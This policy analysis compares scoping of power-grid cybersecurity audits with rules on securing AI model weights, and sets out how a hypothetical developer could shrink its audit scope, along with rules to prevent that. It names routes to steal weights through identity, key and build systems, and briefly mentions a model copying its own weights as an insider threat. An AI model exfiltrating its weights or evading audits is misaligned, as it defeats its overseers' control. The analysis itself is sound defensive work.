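Nobody publishes how many systems have moved from medium to low impact, or how many low-impact systems should have been rated medium from the start. The cases show that companies have used each mechanism, but not how often. FERC noted in the Federal Register (2026) that most BES Cyber Systems are low impact, so a low rating is not suspicious in itself.

The federal audits are the best evidence of wrong ratings, but their summaries are anonymous. A reader cannot tell whether a company that divided its control center in 2024 also left out small generators a year later, or whether anyone corrected the ratings. Tracking the findings over time has also become slightly harder because, according to Ampyx Cyber, the 2026 report omits the appendix of past lessons and refers readers to a summary on FERC's website.

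Intent is even harder to determine. Of the three control center findings, only the one in the 2024 FERC summary includes a motive. Interviews may not reveal intent reliably either. Sahin and colleagues warn that their participants may have given socially acceptable answers despite being promised anonymity. Most participants had also worked on implementing the standards, which may have biased the results toward the utilities' point of view.

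Much of the remaining evidence comes from consultants and software vendors. They see inside more utilities than federal auditors do, and several previously worked as auditors or for utilities. But they sell help with compliance, so they benefit when the rules seem difficult or mistakes seem common. Client confidentiality is a good reason for them to leave out names, but it makes their accounts hard to check.

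The table doesn't show what share of scope reductions are harmful, because its cases could be skewed in either direction. A company that successfully hid a false split would not appear in any audit summary, so the worst cases may be missing. Lawful splits also get little attention, because auditors have no reason to write a lesson about a plant that got its rating right.

Even the judgment that an attacker's reach shrank is less certain than a count of megawatts. Dempsey points out that auditors can confirm that a cybersecurity control exists but cannot measure how well it performs. He contrasts this with the US rule for child-resistant medicine caps, which requires that at least 85 percent of a test group of 200 children aged 42 to 51 months fail to open the cap within five minutes. No comparable test exists for the firewall between two generating units. An auditor can have specialists try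 to break through it, but if they fail, a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

NERC could fill some of these gaps without identifying anyone. Each year it could publish how many systems and control centers changed rating, under which criterion, and whether the owner had altered equipment, sold assets or only revised its list. Regional bodies would have to collect this from utilities, since audits cover only some companies and the current rules do not require an inventory of low-impact systems.

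## Which systems AI security rules cover when they protect model weights

A grid auditor who doubts a utility's rating can check it against a published definition and a megawatt threshold. An auditor of an AI company's model weight security has no equivalent. The EU, California and New York have adopted rules on advanced AI models, the largest developers have written their own security policies, and six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. None of these rules or policies lists the systems an auditor must examine.

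### Where a developer keeps its weights

A hypothetical AI developer's best model has one trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up two terabytes, which fits on one large disk. A thief could get the whole model by stealing any one of the developer's many complete copies.

The developer trains the model on a cluster of thousands of chips. Chips often fail during training, so the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. A 60-day run that saves a checkpoint every two hours produces 720 of them, and the last few dozen are nearly as capable as the finished model. The checkpoints stay in storage until someone deletes them.

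Engineers then copy the finished weights to the serving fleet, the servers that answer customers' requests. Each group of servers that runs the model needs a full copy. Other teams make more copies as they test and adapt the model.

| Place | What it holds | Why a developer might overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The current weights, spread over many chips | The model may not have a name yet |
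| Checkpoint storage | Hundreds of earlier versions | Staff may think of them as backups |
| Serving fleet | Many full copies, in memory and on disks | Customers can use the model but cannot download it |
| Test environments | Copies for evaluation, some without the usual safeguards | Staff may set them up for a short project |
| Fine-tuned copies | The original weights with small changes | They may have a different product name |
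| Compressed copies | Nearly the same model in less space | They are slightly less accurate, so they may seem less valuable |
| Cloud partners | Copies in another company's data centers | The developer does not run the buildings or the hardware |

Product names don't reliably show which copies of model weights matter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, restricts its Mythos 5 model to invited users and sells Fable 5 more widely. According to a personal blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters against dangerous requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5's.

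Compressed copies are quicker to steal. If engineers store each weight in half a byte instead of two, the hypothetical model shrinks to half a terabyte. If the developer limits its servers' outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, a thief would need about 44 hours to send out the full model but only 11 for the compressed one, so the developer would have a quarter of the time to notice.

### Systems that hold no weights but can release them

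An intruder may be able to get the weights without breaking into the machines that store them. The developer's identity system records who works for the developer and what each person may open. An intruder who controls it can create an account with access to the checkpoints and log in like an employee. The key management system holds the keys that decrypt stored weights, so an intruder who controls it can read any encrypted copy.

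The build system turns programmers' code into the software that runs on the developer's servers. An intruder who adds a few lines of code there could make the servers send out the weights in small pieces, using the access they need for their normal work. Administrators' tools are just as risky, because anyone who can back up a server's disk can copy whatever is on it. The CIP standards cover firewalls and remote-access servers for a similar reason.

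It is hard to decide where a list of such systems should end. The build system takes code from a repository, engineers change that code from their laptops, and the laptops install updates from outside suppliers. An intruder could reach the weights through any of these. If the developer listed them all, the audit would cover most of the company, and the auditors would have little time for each system. If the developer listed only the disks that store the weights, the audit would miss some of the easiest ways to steal them.

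In October 2024, Anthropic described the security controls it planned for more dangerous models, and its description is a useful guide to the kinds of system that matter. Several employees would have to approve access to the weights, and researchers would get tools that did not give them direct access. The company also planned to list the software it used in development and deployment, check where its software packages came from, audit its cloud environments and have its security team review changes to infrastructure. These plans cover the weights and most of the systems that could release them. But Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding, and they don't identify particular systems that an auditor could look for.

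People can also misuse a model without access to its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used the key to run Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, outside their assigned work. Nobody took any weights. An audit of weight security could reasonably leave out the contractors' platform, but only after someone confirmed that the platform offered no route to the weights.

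### How three texts draw the line

The table compares the security commitment in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI; California's SB 53, as summarized by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025); and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Question | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's policy |
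|---|---|---|---|
| Which models count? | Models with "systemic risk", unless a model that anyone can download is more capable | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while their weights are "unreleased" | Depends on which dangerous capabilities a model has |
| Which systems count? | Places that store weights, interfaces to the weights, and the wider company for some measures | Not specified | No fixed list |
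| Which attackers count? | The company chooses, but must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state | "Internal or external parties" | Depends on the model's capabilities; the 2025 standard excluded some insiders |
| Who draws the boundary? | The company | The company | Anthropic |
| Does an outsider check it? | Only if the company needs a security review | Not required | Outsiders review some risk reports, but not specifically the boundary |

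The EU code gives the most detail about systems. In all three cases, the developer makes the first decision about what to protect, as utilities did under the first CIP standards.

### The EU code of practice

The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. They may comply in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

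Its security commitment covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The people who led the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing a model when a better one is free. But someone has to compare the two models, and the result may depend on the tests they choose.

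Developers must protect a model until they publish its weights for download or securely delete them. A model that customers can use but not download therefore stays in scope.

The code's closest equivalent to an asset list is a secure internal registry of "all devices and locations where model parameters [weights] are stored". The invented developer's registry should include the 720 checkpoints, the serving fleet and any copies at a cloud partner. The CIP standards do not require such a list for low-impact systems.

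The measures don't mention fine-tuned or compressed copies. But the code tells companies to interpret its terms in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The measures should therefore cover a compressed copy that can do nearly everything the original can, even though a developer might argue that fine-tuned and compressed copies are different models.

The code deals less consistently with systems that hold no weights. It requires background checks for people who may gain access to unreleased weights or to "systems that manage the access to such parameters". That phrase clearly describes an identity system and probably a key management system, but it appears only in the measure on background checks, so it does not set the scope of the other measures.

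Some of the other measures still cover these systems. Developers must review software interfaces that have access to the weights, store encryption keys on a dedicated security chip, and install intrusion detection on all networks and devices. Because intrusion detection must cover every device, developers don't have to decide which devices matter. Developers may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

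Developers also choose which attackers to defend against, but they must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The list does not include foreign intelligence services by name, so a developer would have to include them only if it expected them to attack. The choice affects which systems need protection, because a criminal might look for a badly secured server, while a state might tamper with equipment before it reaches the data center.

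The code calls for regular outside security reviews, "as appropriate", only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company makes that judgment. The company must describe its security measures to the EU's AI Office and, as far as confidentiality allows, provide any outside reviews it has. The code does not specifically require the company to hand over its registry of weight copies, and without the registry the Office could not easily tell whether a copy was missing from it.

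The code's security commitment applies throughout a model's life, including its development, but these reports are due when a company puts a model on the market. A company may therefore never have to report on a model it keeps for itself, even though that model's weights could be the most valuable it has. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a more capable model in August 2026 that it did not plan to release externally.

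### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from "unauthorized modification or transfer". By including modification, the law covers sabotage as well as theft. An intruder could change the weights during training and alter the model's behavior without copying them, so the systems that control training matter even if they can't be used to steal the weights.

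The word "unreleased" is less clear than the EU code's wording. It could mean weights that the developer has not published, or the weights of a model it has not yet launched. The first reading fits the law's purpose much better. Under the second, the law would stop covering a model's weights when customers started using the model, even though stealing them would do just as much harm as before.

The law does not specify which systems a developer's practices must cover, so a developer could describe its controls on checkpoint storage in detail and those on its build system in one sentence. The framework must also address the use of outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, but that does not require an audit of weight security. Developers must update the framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure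 Law* (2025). The update would be a natural time for a developer to reconsider which systems its practices cover.

Outsiders may not be able to judge that boundary from the published framework, because developers can redact it to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Some redaction is sensible because a full list of the machines that store weights would help a thief decide where to start. But someone with access to the unredacted version then has to check the list.

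New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A recent amendment brought it closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must write and publish safety protocols, so they again make the first decision about what to cover. The final act omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

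New York's RAISE Act covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties for "large" developers begin at $500 million in revenue, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). California's law has the same computing threshold. If the hypothetical developer trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU would presume that the model had systemic risk, but neither state's law would cover the developer, however capable the model was.

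New York's definition also leaves out companies that only host other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A cloud company could therefore store the weights without having a frontier developer's duties under the act. The grid has a similar gap, since a contractor can run several companies' power plants without being on NERC's register. A developer's contract could require its cloud partner to meet certain standards, but an auditor would also need the right to inspect the partner's systems.

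### RAND's security levels and the companies' own policies

Much of the current thinking about weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organization. It describes 38 ways of attacking a developer and five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
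| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

These levels affect scope indirectly. A developer aiming for SL3 should protect every system that a criminal syndicate or an insider could realistically use to get the weights. This makes it harder to leave out an identity system just because it stores no weights. But two competent auditors could disagree about what an attacker could realistically do and draw different boundaries. A bright-line rule would be easier to check, though it might not cover a new method of attack.

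The levels have since appeared in codes and company policies. The EU code names RAND's report as guidance that developers can use to explain their security measures. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, set a goal of at least SL3 in its example policy for developers, the *Safety and Security Framework*.

Anthropic's policy also refers to the levels, but it separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the protections it calls ASL-3. It recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, so an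 auditor who checked the company against SL4 would be using a standard it has not promised to meet.

Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, partly to make the weights harder to steal. That month it also changed the security standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working for a state. It had previously expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The change matters for scope because a developer that does not try to stop skilled employees has less reason to restrict the build system or administrators' tools, which those employees may already have access to.

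The recommendations for the industry go much further. For models that could automate AI research, they cover malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. But they say developers need not treat other groups as threats to their weights if those groups are bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime.

Until 2026, Anthropic defined its safety levels partly through lists of required controls. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this approach for future models, calling a specific list "overly rigid". The company now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. This lets the company respond to new attacks without rewriting the policy, but auditors have no fixed list to check the developer's systems against.

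Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a published Anthropic risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has redacted it significantly. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version and judge its reasoning and evidence. The policy asks for reviewers with expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is a different skill from finding a forgotten copy on a network. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Either review might uncover a missing system, but neither requires a search for one.

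The current policy also includes a plan to log and analyze "all critical AI-development activities" once models can greatly speed up research. The logs would help an auditor work out who had handled the weights, although someone must first decide which activities are critical. According to the post on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one form of monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

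OpenAI and Google DeepMind also link security to what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for stronger security controls when a model reaches the capability level the company calls High. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND levels for models that reach certain thresholds. Each company decides whether its own model has reached the threshold, and so when the stricter security applies.

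### The White House accord

The nearest prospect of outside auditing in the United States is an accord between the White House and AI companies. White House officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on December 3, 2026, to set dates, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
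|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the accord nonbinding. The companies could therefore miss these deadlines without breaking a law, though they would do so publicly.

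The White House said the auditors would "monitor model safety", and the internal controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Both phrases are mainly about a model's behavior. Weight security is mainly about what people can do to the model, and an auditor could examine the model's behavior thoroughly without checking who can read the checkpoints or change the build system. The two overlap if a model tries to copy its own weights to another machine, which the EU code includes among its insider threats.

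The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts may have to define the work without those standards. The White House's phrase "minimum internal standards" also suggests that each company could write its own. If so, auditors at two companies could each report that the company met its standards after examining very different sets of systems.

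The White House statement, as Reuters reported it, does not define which systems the auditors will examine. The laws in California and New York neither require an outside audit of weight security nor list the systems that one should cover. An auditor could start with the EU code's registry of stored weights, if the developer keeps one, but would still have to find any copies missing from it and decide which other systems could release the weights.

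## How an AI developer's audit scope could shrink, and rules that would prevent it

If an AI company decides which systems its auditors will examine, it could shorten the list in the same ways utilities did. The example below applies those methods to an invented developer. It is inferred from the grid cases and does not describe anything an AI company has done.

### Ten systems under a loosely worded rule

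The developer is the hypothetical one whose best-selling model has one trillion weights. It has ten systems.

| System | What it does | Holds weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Trains updates to the model on sale | Yes |
| Checkpoint store | Keeps 720 saved versions of that model | Yes |
| Serving fleet | Answers customers' requests | Yes |
| Research cluster | Runs a newer, more capable model that only staff use | Yes |
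| Identity system | Decides what each employee may open | No |
| Key management system | Holds the keys that decrypt stored weights | No |
| Build system | Produces the software that runs on the other systems | No |
| Gateway | Passes commands from staff laptops to the clusters | No |
| Staff laptops | Let engineers write code and start jobs | No |
| Payroll system | Pays the staff | No |

Suppose an audit rule sets strict requirements for any developer system that stores at least half the weights of a production model, and for every system connected to one of those. Other systems are not audited. On a fair reading, the rule covers every system except payroll. The research cluster's model counts as a production model because staff use it in their daily work, and the laptops count as connected systems because staff use them to send commands to the clusters.

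The developer writes the list, as utilities do. It could shorten the list by leaving something out, or by interpreting the terms "connected", "half", "production" or "the developer's" so that they cover less.

### Five ways to shorten the list

The easiest way to shrink the audit's scope is to leave out the checkpoint store, which staff may do by forgetting it. The audit then covers eight systems instead of nine, and the 720 copies are as easy to steal as before. Companies that handle payment cards have made this mistake by accident. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance Clarifies Scoping Principles Outlined in the PCI Data Security Standard* (2016), investigators kept finding that breached companies had not known the compromised systems contained card data.

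The developer could lower the risk by deleting the whole store after training and keeping the final weights somewhere the audit already covers. A thief would then have one fewer place to break into. Deleting 700 of the 720 checkpoints would help much less, because a thief needs only one.

Staff log in to the gateway, which then opens its own session with a cluster, so the developer could argue that the gateway breaks the connection and the laptops fall outside the audit. Some transmission companies argued much the same about relays behind a login. Here too, someone who takes over an employee's laptop may be able to do whatever the gateway lets that employee do, so the auditor has to test what the gateway permits. If it lets staff start approved jobs but never read or export weights, the laptops matter much less, and the developer has a good case for lighter requirements on them.

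The developer could also divide the checkpoint store into three, each holding a third of every checkpoint, so that none holds half the weights. An intruder could still get the whole model through one administrator's account if that account opens all three stores, but would have to get past three sets of controls if separate teams control the stores and no account opens more than one. Because a third of the weights will not run as a complete model, splitting the store under separate control could protect stored weights better than a similar split protects a power plant, where losing one unit already does harm. This works only for storage, because the servers that answer a customer's request must together hold all the weights, as must the training cluster.

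Setting the threshold in terabytes would create another problem, because the developer could take a copy below a one-terabyte line by compressing it.

If the developer calls its newest model a research prototype, the audit no longer covers the research cluster. Some solar farm owners similarly treated running plants as unfinished. These weights are the developer's most capable, and the label does not make them less valuable to a thief. The risk may be lower if the developer keeps a single copy and lets only ten researchers use it. It may also be higher, since researchers may want direct access to the weights, which the staff of a commercial service never need.

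Finally, the developer could move the serving fleet to an affiliate or a cloud vendor and say that the servers are no longer its own. Moving it to an affiliate with the same staff, accounts and buildings would change only the owner's name. A cloud vendor may defend its data centers better than the developer could, which would lower the risk if the developer shuts down its old fleet. But attackers could also reach the weights through the vendor's staff and systems. If the vendor hosts three developers' models on shared systems, one break-in might expose all three, just as a break-in at a shared control room might affect several companies' power plants.

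A developer that made all these changes would leave five systems in the audit. Of the four places that hold weights, only the training cluster would remain.

### How the payment card industry follows connections

Companies that store, process or transmit card data follow the PCI Security Standards Council's Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017), written for an earlier version of the standard, advises companies to assume that everything is in scope until they have verified otherwise.

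The audit scope starts with systems that handle card data and anything on the same network segment. It also includes any system that can connect to these, even through another system, and any that affects their security, such as login servers and firewalls. A connection brings a system into scope even if it carries only a few permitted services.

To leave a system out of the audit, the company must show that an attacker with full administrator access to it could not affect the security of the card data. This is a much better test than asking whether the system holds card data. Applied to model weights, it would keep the hypothetical developer's identity, key management and build systems in the audit, although none of them stores weights.

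One of the Council's worked examples closely resembles the gateway. An administrator on the ordinary office network reaches the card systems through an intermediate machine called a jump box. The administrator's workstation stays fully in scope, even though logging in to the jump box requires a separate account and a second login check. The rest of the office network can stay out of scope only after the company has tested the controls that keep it away from the card data.

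The company draws the boundary, and the assessor must confirm that it has done so properly. The Council warns that separate network segments are not enough by themselves. The company must also arrange penetration tests, in which specialists try to break through the separation. The current version requires these tests at least every 12 months and after any change to the separation, according to WithPCI's *11.4.5 If segmentation is used to isolate the CDE from other networks*, an unofficial copy of the text. Companies that provide services to others must test every six months, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*. CIP-002 does not require such a test of the separation between a power plant's units.

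According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the standard had long required companies to validate their scope, but assessors did not give that step a firm pass or fail, and many companies neglected it. Version 4.0 made scope validation a requirement that assessors mark like any other. A company must now record its justification for every environment it leaves out, according to Cloudaware, which reproduces the requirement's wording.

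### What the US defense program does differently

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether US defense contractors protect controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Level 2 applies 110 security requirements, and Level 3 adds 24 more. The CMMC regulation sorts a contractor's systems by what they can do with the information and whether they help protect it.

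The table applies both programs to the invented developer, as if its weights were card data or controlled information. The classifications are inference.

| System | PCI DSS | CMMC Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The four that hold weights | In scope | In scope, for all requirements |
| Identity and key management systems | In scope | In scope, for the requirements relevant to their security role |
| Build system | In scope, because it can change the others | Depends on whether it has a security role or could handle the information |
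| Gateway | In scope | In scope |
| Staff laptops that use the gateway | In scope | Out of scope if they exchange only screen images, keystrokes and mouse movements |
| Payroll system | Out of scope if tests confirm the separation | Out of scope if separated |

PCI counts a laptop that only displays a remote desktop, but CMMC does not, because the protected information never reaches it. Excluding the laptop makes sense if the main fear is that an employee will lose one with files on it. It makes less sense for model weights, because someone in control of the laptop might still send commands to a cluster. The PCI rule is therefore safer for weights, unless tests show that no command sent through the gateway can release them.

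CMMC also has a category for systems that can handle controlled information but, under company policy, are not supposed to. If the contractor documents them well, a Level 2 assessor normally checks no further. If something raises doubts, the assessor may make a limited check that does not materially add to the time or cost. At Level 3, assessors treat the same systems as if they held the information. The Level 3 approach fits an AI developer better, because a test server that can reach the checkpoint store and hold the whole model needs more protection than a policy against copying weights to it.

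Level 2 assessors do not check excluded systems. The contractor must be ready to justify each exclusion but, according to DoD's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024), does not have to document the excluded systems, so an assessor who wanted to question an exclusion might have no list to start from. Level 3 requires automated tools that discover and inventory systems, and yearly penetration tests.

CMMC is clearer about outside companies. A cloud provider that handles controlled information must meet a federal security standard. If other outside providers handle that information, the contractor's own assessment covers their services. Under the guide, a provider can count as external even if it belongs to the same corporate group as the contractor. If the invented developer moved its serving fleet to an affiliate under rules like these, the audit would still cover it.

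### Seven rules for drawing the boundary

The grid cases and these two programs suggest seven rules. No single rule would deal with all five changes.

| Rule | What it would catch in the example | What it would miss by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Count every system unless the developer justifies leaving it out | The checkpoint store, if staff know it exists | A store that everybody has forgotten |
| Follow access paths | The laptops behind the gateway | Paths that nobody has mapped |
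| Judge by capability, not by labels or formal authority | The research model and the affiliate's servers | Disputes about how capable a model is |
| Add up systems under common control | The three partial stores | Separately run stores with the same flaw |
| Sample the excluded systems | The forgotten store, some of the time | Most omissions, if the sample is small |
| Require notice of scope changes | The new label and the move to another host | Changes that staff don't recognize as affecting scope |
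| Set minimum requirements for everything | None of the changes, though it limits the harm | Any system that needs stronger protection |

Requiring a reason for every exclusion puts Assante's "rule out" approach into practice. The developer might need only a sentence and a test result to exclude its payroll system, but it would struggle to write an honest reason for excluding the checkpoint store.

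Following access paths could bring the whole company into scope, since nearly every system connects to some other system. Under the PCI standard, the path ends at a barrier that testers have tried and failed to cross. By that rule, payroll can stay out of scope even if its staff log in through the same identity system that protects the weights, as long as tests show that nobody can get from payroll through the identity system to the weights. These barriers may be hard to find in practice. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) acknowledges that newer designs make it more complex to determine scope and keep networks separate.

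A regime that judges by capability must define what it protects, which has been a problem for defense contractors. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports complaints that the government marks controlled information inconsistently, and requests for guidance to clarify the scope. An AI rule could avoid some of this by covering any set of weights from which someone could run a model about as capable as the protected one. That would include late checkpoints, compressed copies and research models, whatever the developer calls them. The rule would also define access as the ability to open the weights, rather than permission under a contract.

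A rule that adds up systems under common control would count the three partial stores as one if a single account, team or company can open them all. If none can, the rule should count them separately, or the developer would have no reason to separate them. The rule also has to cover a vendor that hosts several developers' models, because no single developer's audit would show how much one break-in at the vendor could expose.

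Sampling gives auditors a chance of finding systems the developer forgot, but a small random sample will often miss them. Suppose a larger developer leaves 400 systems out of the audit, and four of them hold weights. An auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 19 percent chance of finding at least one of the four. The auditor would have to check 175 to have a 90 percent chance.

A better method is to search by file size. A compressed copy of the hypothetical model takes up 500 gigabytes, so the auditor could ask for a list of every storage location that contains more than 100 gigabytes and check what each one holds. Payment card assessors can't search this way because a card number takes up only a few bytes.

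A yearly list would soon be out of date at a company that adds servers every week. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made a similar complaint about CMMC, saying it checks security at a single point in time. But if the developer had to report every new server, auditors would ignore most of the notices. Under the defense guide, a contractor needs a new assessment after a significant change to its architecture or boundary, such as a merger, but not when it adds equipment within the boundary under its existing security plan. An AI developer could likewise report only when it removes a system from the audit, starts keeping weights in a new place, or gives another company access to them. According to WithPCI, an appendix to the card standard requires some companies to go further, by confirming their scope every three months and working out how each change to a system or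 network affects it.

Minimum requirements protect the systems that the other rules miss. Attackers often choose excluded systems because companies watch them less closely, as Troy Leach explains in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*. The minimum for an AI developer might include two-factor authentication, prompt security patches and a record of large data transfers. The record would help investigators find out whether anyone had taken the weights from a storage system the developer had forgotten.

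### Objections to a broad scope

A broad scope could leave an auditor too little time for each system, as NERC's review team warned about the grid. Suppose the auditor of the invented developer has 100 working days. An even split would allow 20 days for each system on the shortened list of five, but only 11 for each on the full list of nine. The auditor could instead spend 15 days on each of the four systems that hold weights and six on each of the other five, leaving ten days for excluded systems. Both existing programs work somewhat like this, because a system can be in scope without having to meet every requirement.

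Extra audit days spent on the training cluster also do little to protect the weights if a thief can take them from a checkpoint store that nobody examined.

A broad scope could also discourage developers from isolating their systems, because isolation would save them less. Isolation is also not always practical. In *Organized CMMC RFI Responses* (Waldron, 2026), a contributor from commercial healthcare, where controlled information and patient records may share the same active systems, complained that building separate systems would be difficult and could introduce delays and risks to patient safety. AI researchers might object in the same way if isolation slowed their experiments.

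The PCI standard answers part of this objection by letting a company take its office network out of the assessment, and so save money, if testing shows that the network is properly isolated. An AI regime could likewise exclude laptops behind a gateway that cannot release weights. As on the grid, developers would gain less from isolating systems if the minimum requirements were nearly as strict as the full ones.

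The cost objection has already affected CMMC. On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department (2026), suspended the phase that would have introduced outside assessments in November. Contracting officers must also remove the outside assessments from existing contracts, according to Crowell's *Department of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). Davies's reasons for the suspension were prohibitive costs, especially for small businesses, and too few assessors to do the work in time. The law firm Troutman (2026) reports a Small Business Administration estimate that outside certification can cost a small firm about $593,800.

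The department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, and Davies said more than half favored a pause and some reform. Many respondents were presumably contractors who would have had to pay for the assessments. The assessors, who stood to lose work, asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies accepted that this was unresolved. By late October, the task force reviewing the program had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

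In the meantime, contractors still assess themselves, and the government assesses some of them. Most contractors therefore set their own assessment boundary and check their own security inside it. If an AI regime cut outside testing to save money, developers would do the same, even if its scoping rules were well written.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest AI developers. A $593,800 bill could drive a small manufacturer out of defense work, but it is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. The shortage of assessors may be the harder problem. Auditing weight security requires people who can test a network boundary and also understand how a training cluster works, and they may be scarce.

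### Where the comparison with the grid fails

CIP-002 can use a threshold of 1,500 MW because megawatts are easy to measure and the harm roughly increases with the number lost. The harm from stolen weights doesn't increase with the number of copies taken, because one complete copy gives a thief the entire model. The number of places that hold the weights affects the chance of a theft but not the size of the loss.

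Suppose four places each hold a full copy of the model weights, and each copy has a 0.1 percent chance of being stolen per year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is stolen in a year is about 0.4 percent. The developer then leaves one place out of the audit and neglects it, and the chance of theft there rises to 5 percent. This raises the overall chance to about 5.3 percent, nearly all of it from the excluded place.

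With the same probabilities, four 400 MW power plants would have the same 5.3 percent chance of at least one successful attack. But an attacker would usually disable only one plant, and the reserves could cover the loss. The grid can therefore tolerate a few wrongly excluded systems, while an AI developer cannot. This is a strong reason to count every place that holds a complete copy of the weights, with no size threshold.

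Regulators might still want a threshold for which models deserve protection, but AI models have no good equivalent of the megawatt. Auditors can count the computing operations used in training, but two models trained with the same number may differ greatly in ability. Tests for dangerous abilities are more relevant, though their results depend partly on how hard the developer tries to elicit those abilities.

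Outages also end when operators reconnect a power plant, and a utility that corrects a wrong rating protects the plant from then on. After a theft, a developer can close the gap and replace every password, but it cannot stop the thief from running the stolen model. The harm may fade as better models become free to download, which could take months or years. An audit that finds an unlisted checkpoint store after a theft comes too late to protect those weights. A developer should therefore report a new storage location before it copies the weights there, whereas a utility can reasonably correct its list afterwards.

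A developer's list of where its models are stored is harder to check than a utility's list of power plants. NERC could compare utilities' lists with the plants that existed, because a plant takes years to build and anyone can see it from the road. An engineer can copy a model to a new place in hours, and nobody outside the company would know. Auditors will therefore depend much more on the developer's own records and on searches of its storage.

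Other differences make the AI auditor's work easier. FERC leads only a few audits a year among more than a thousand companies, whereas the White House accord covers six, so each could have a thorough audit every year. A developer also has a commercial reason to protect its weights, because a thief could take business from it. But like a utility, it would not bear all the harm an attack could cause, so it may protect its weights less than the public would want.
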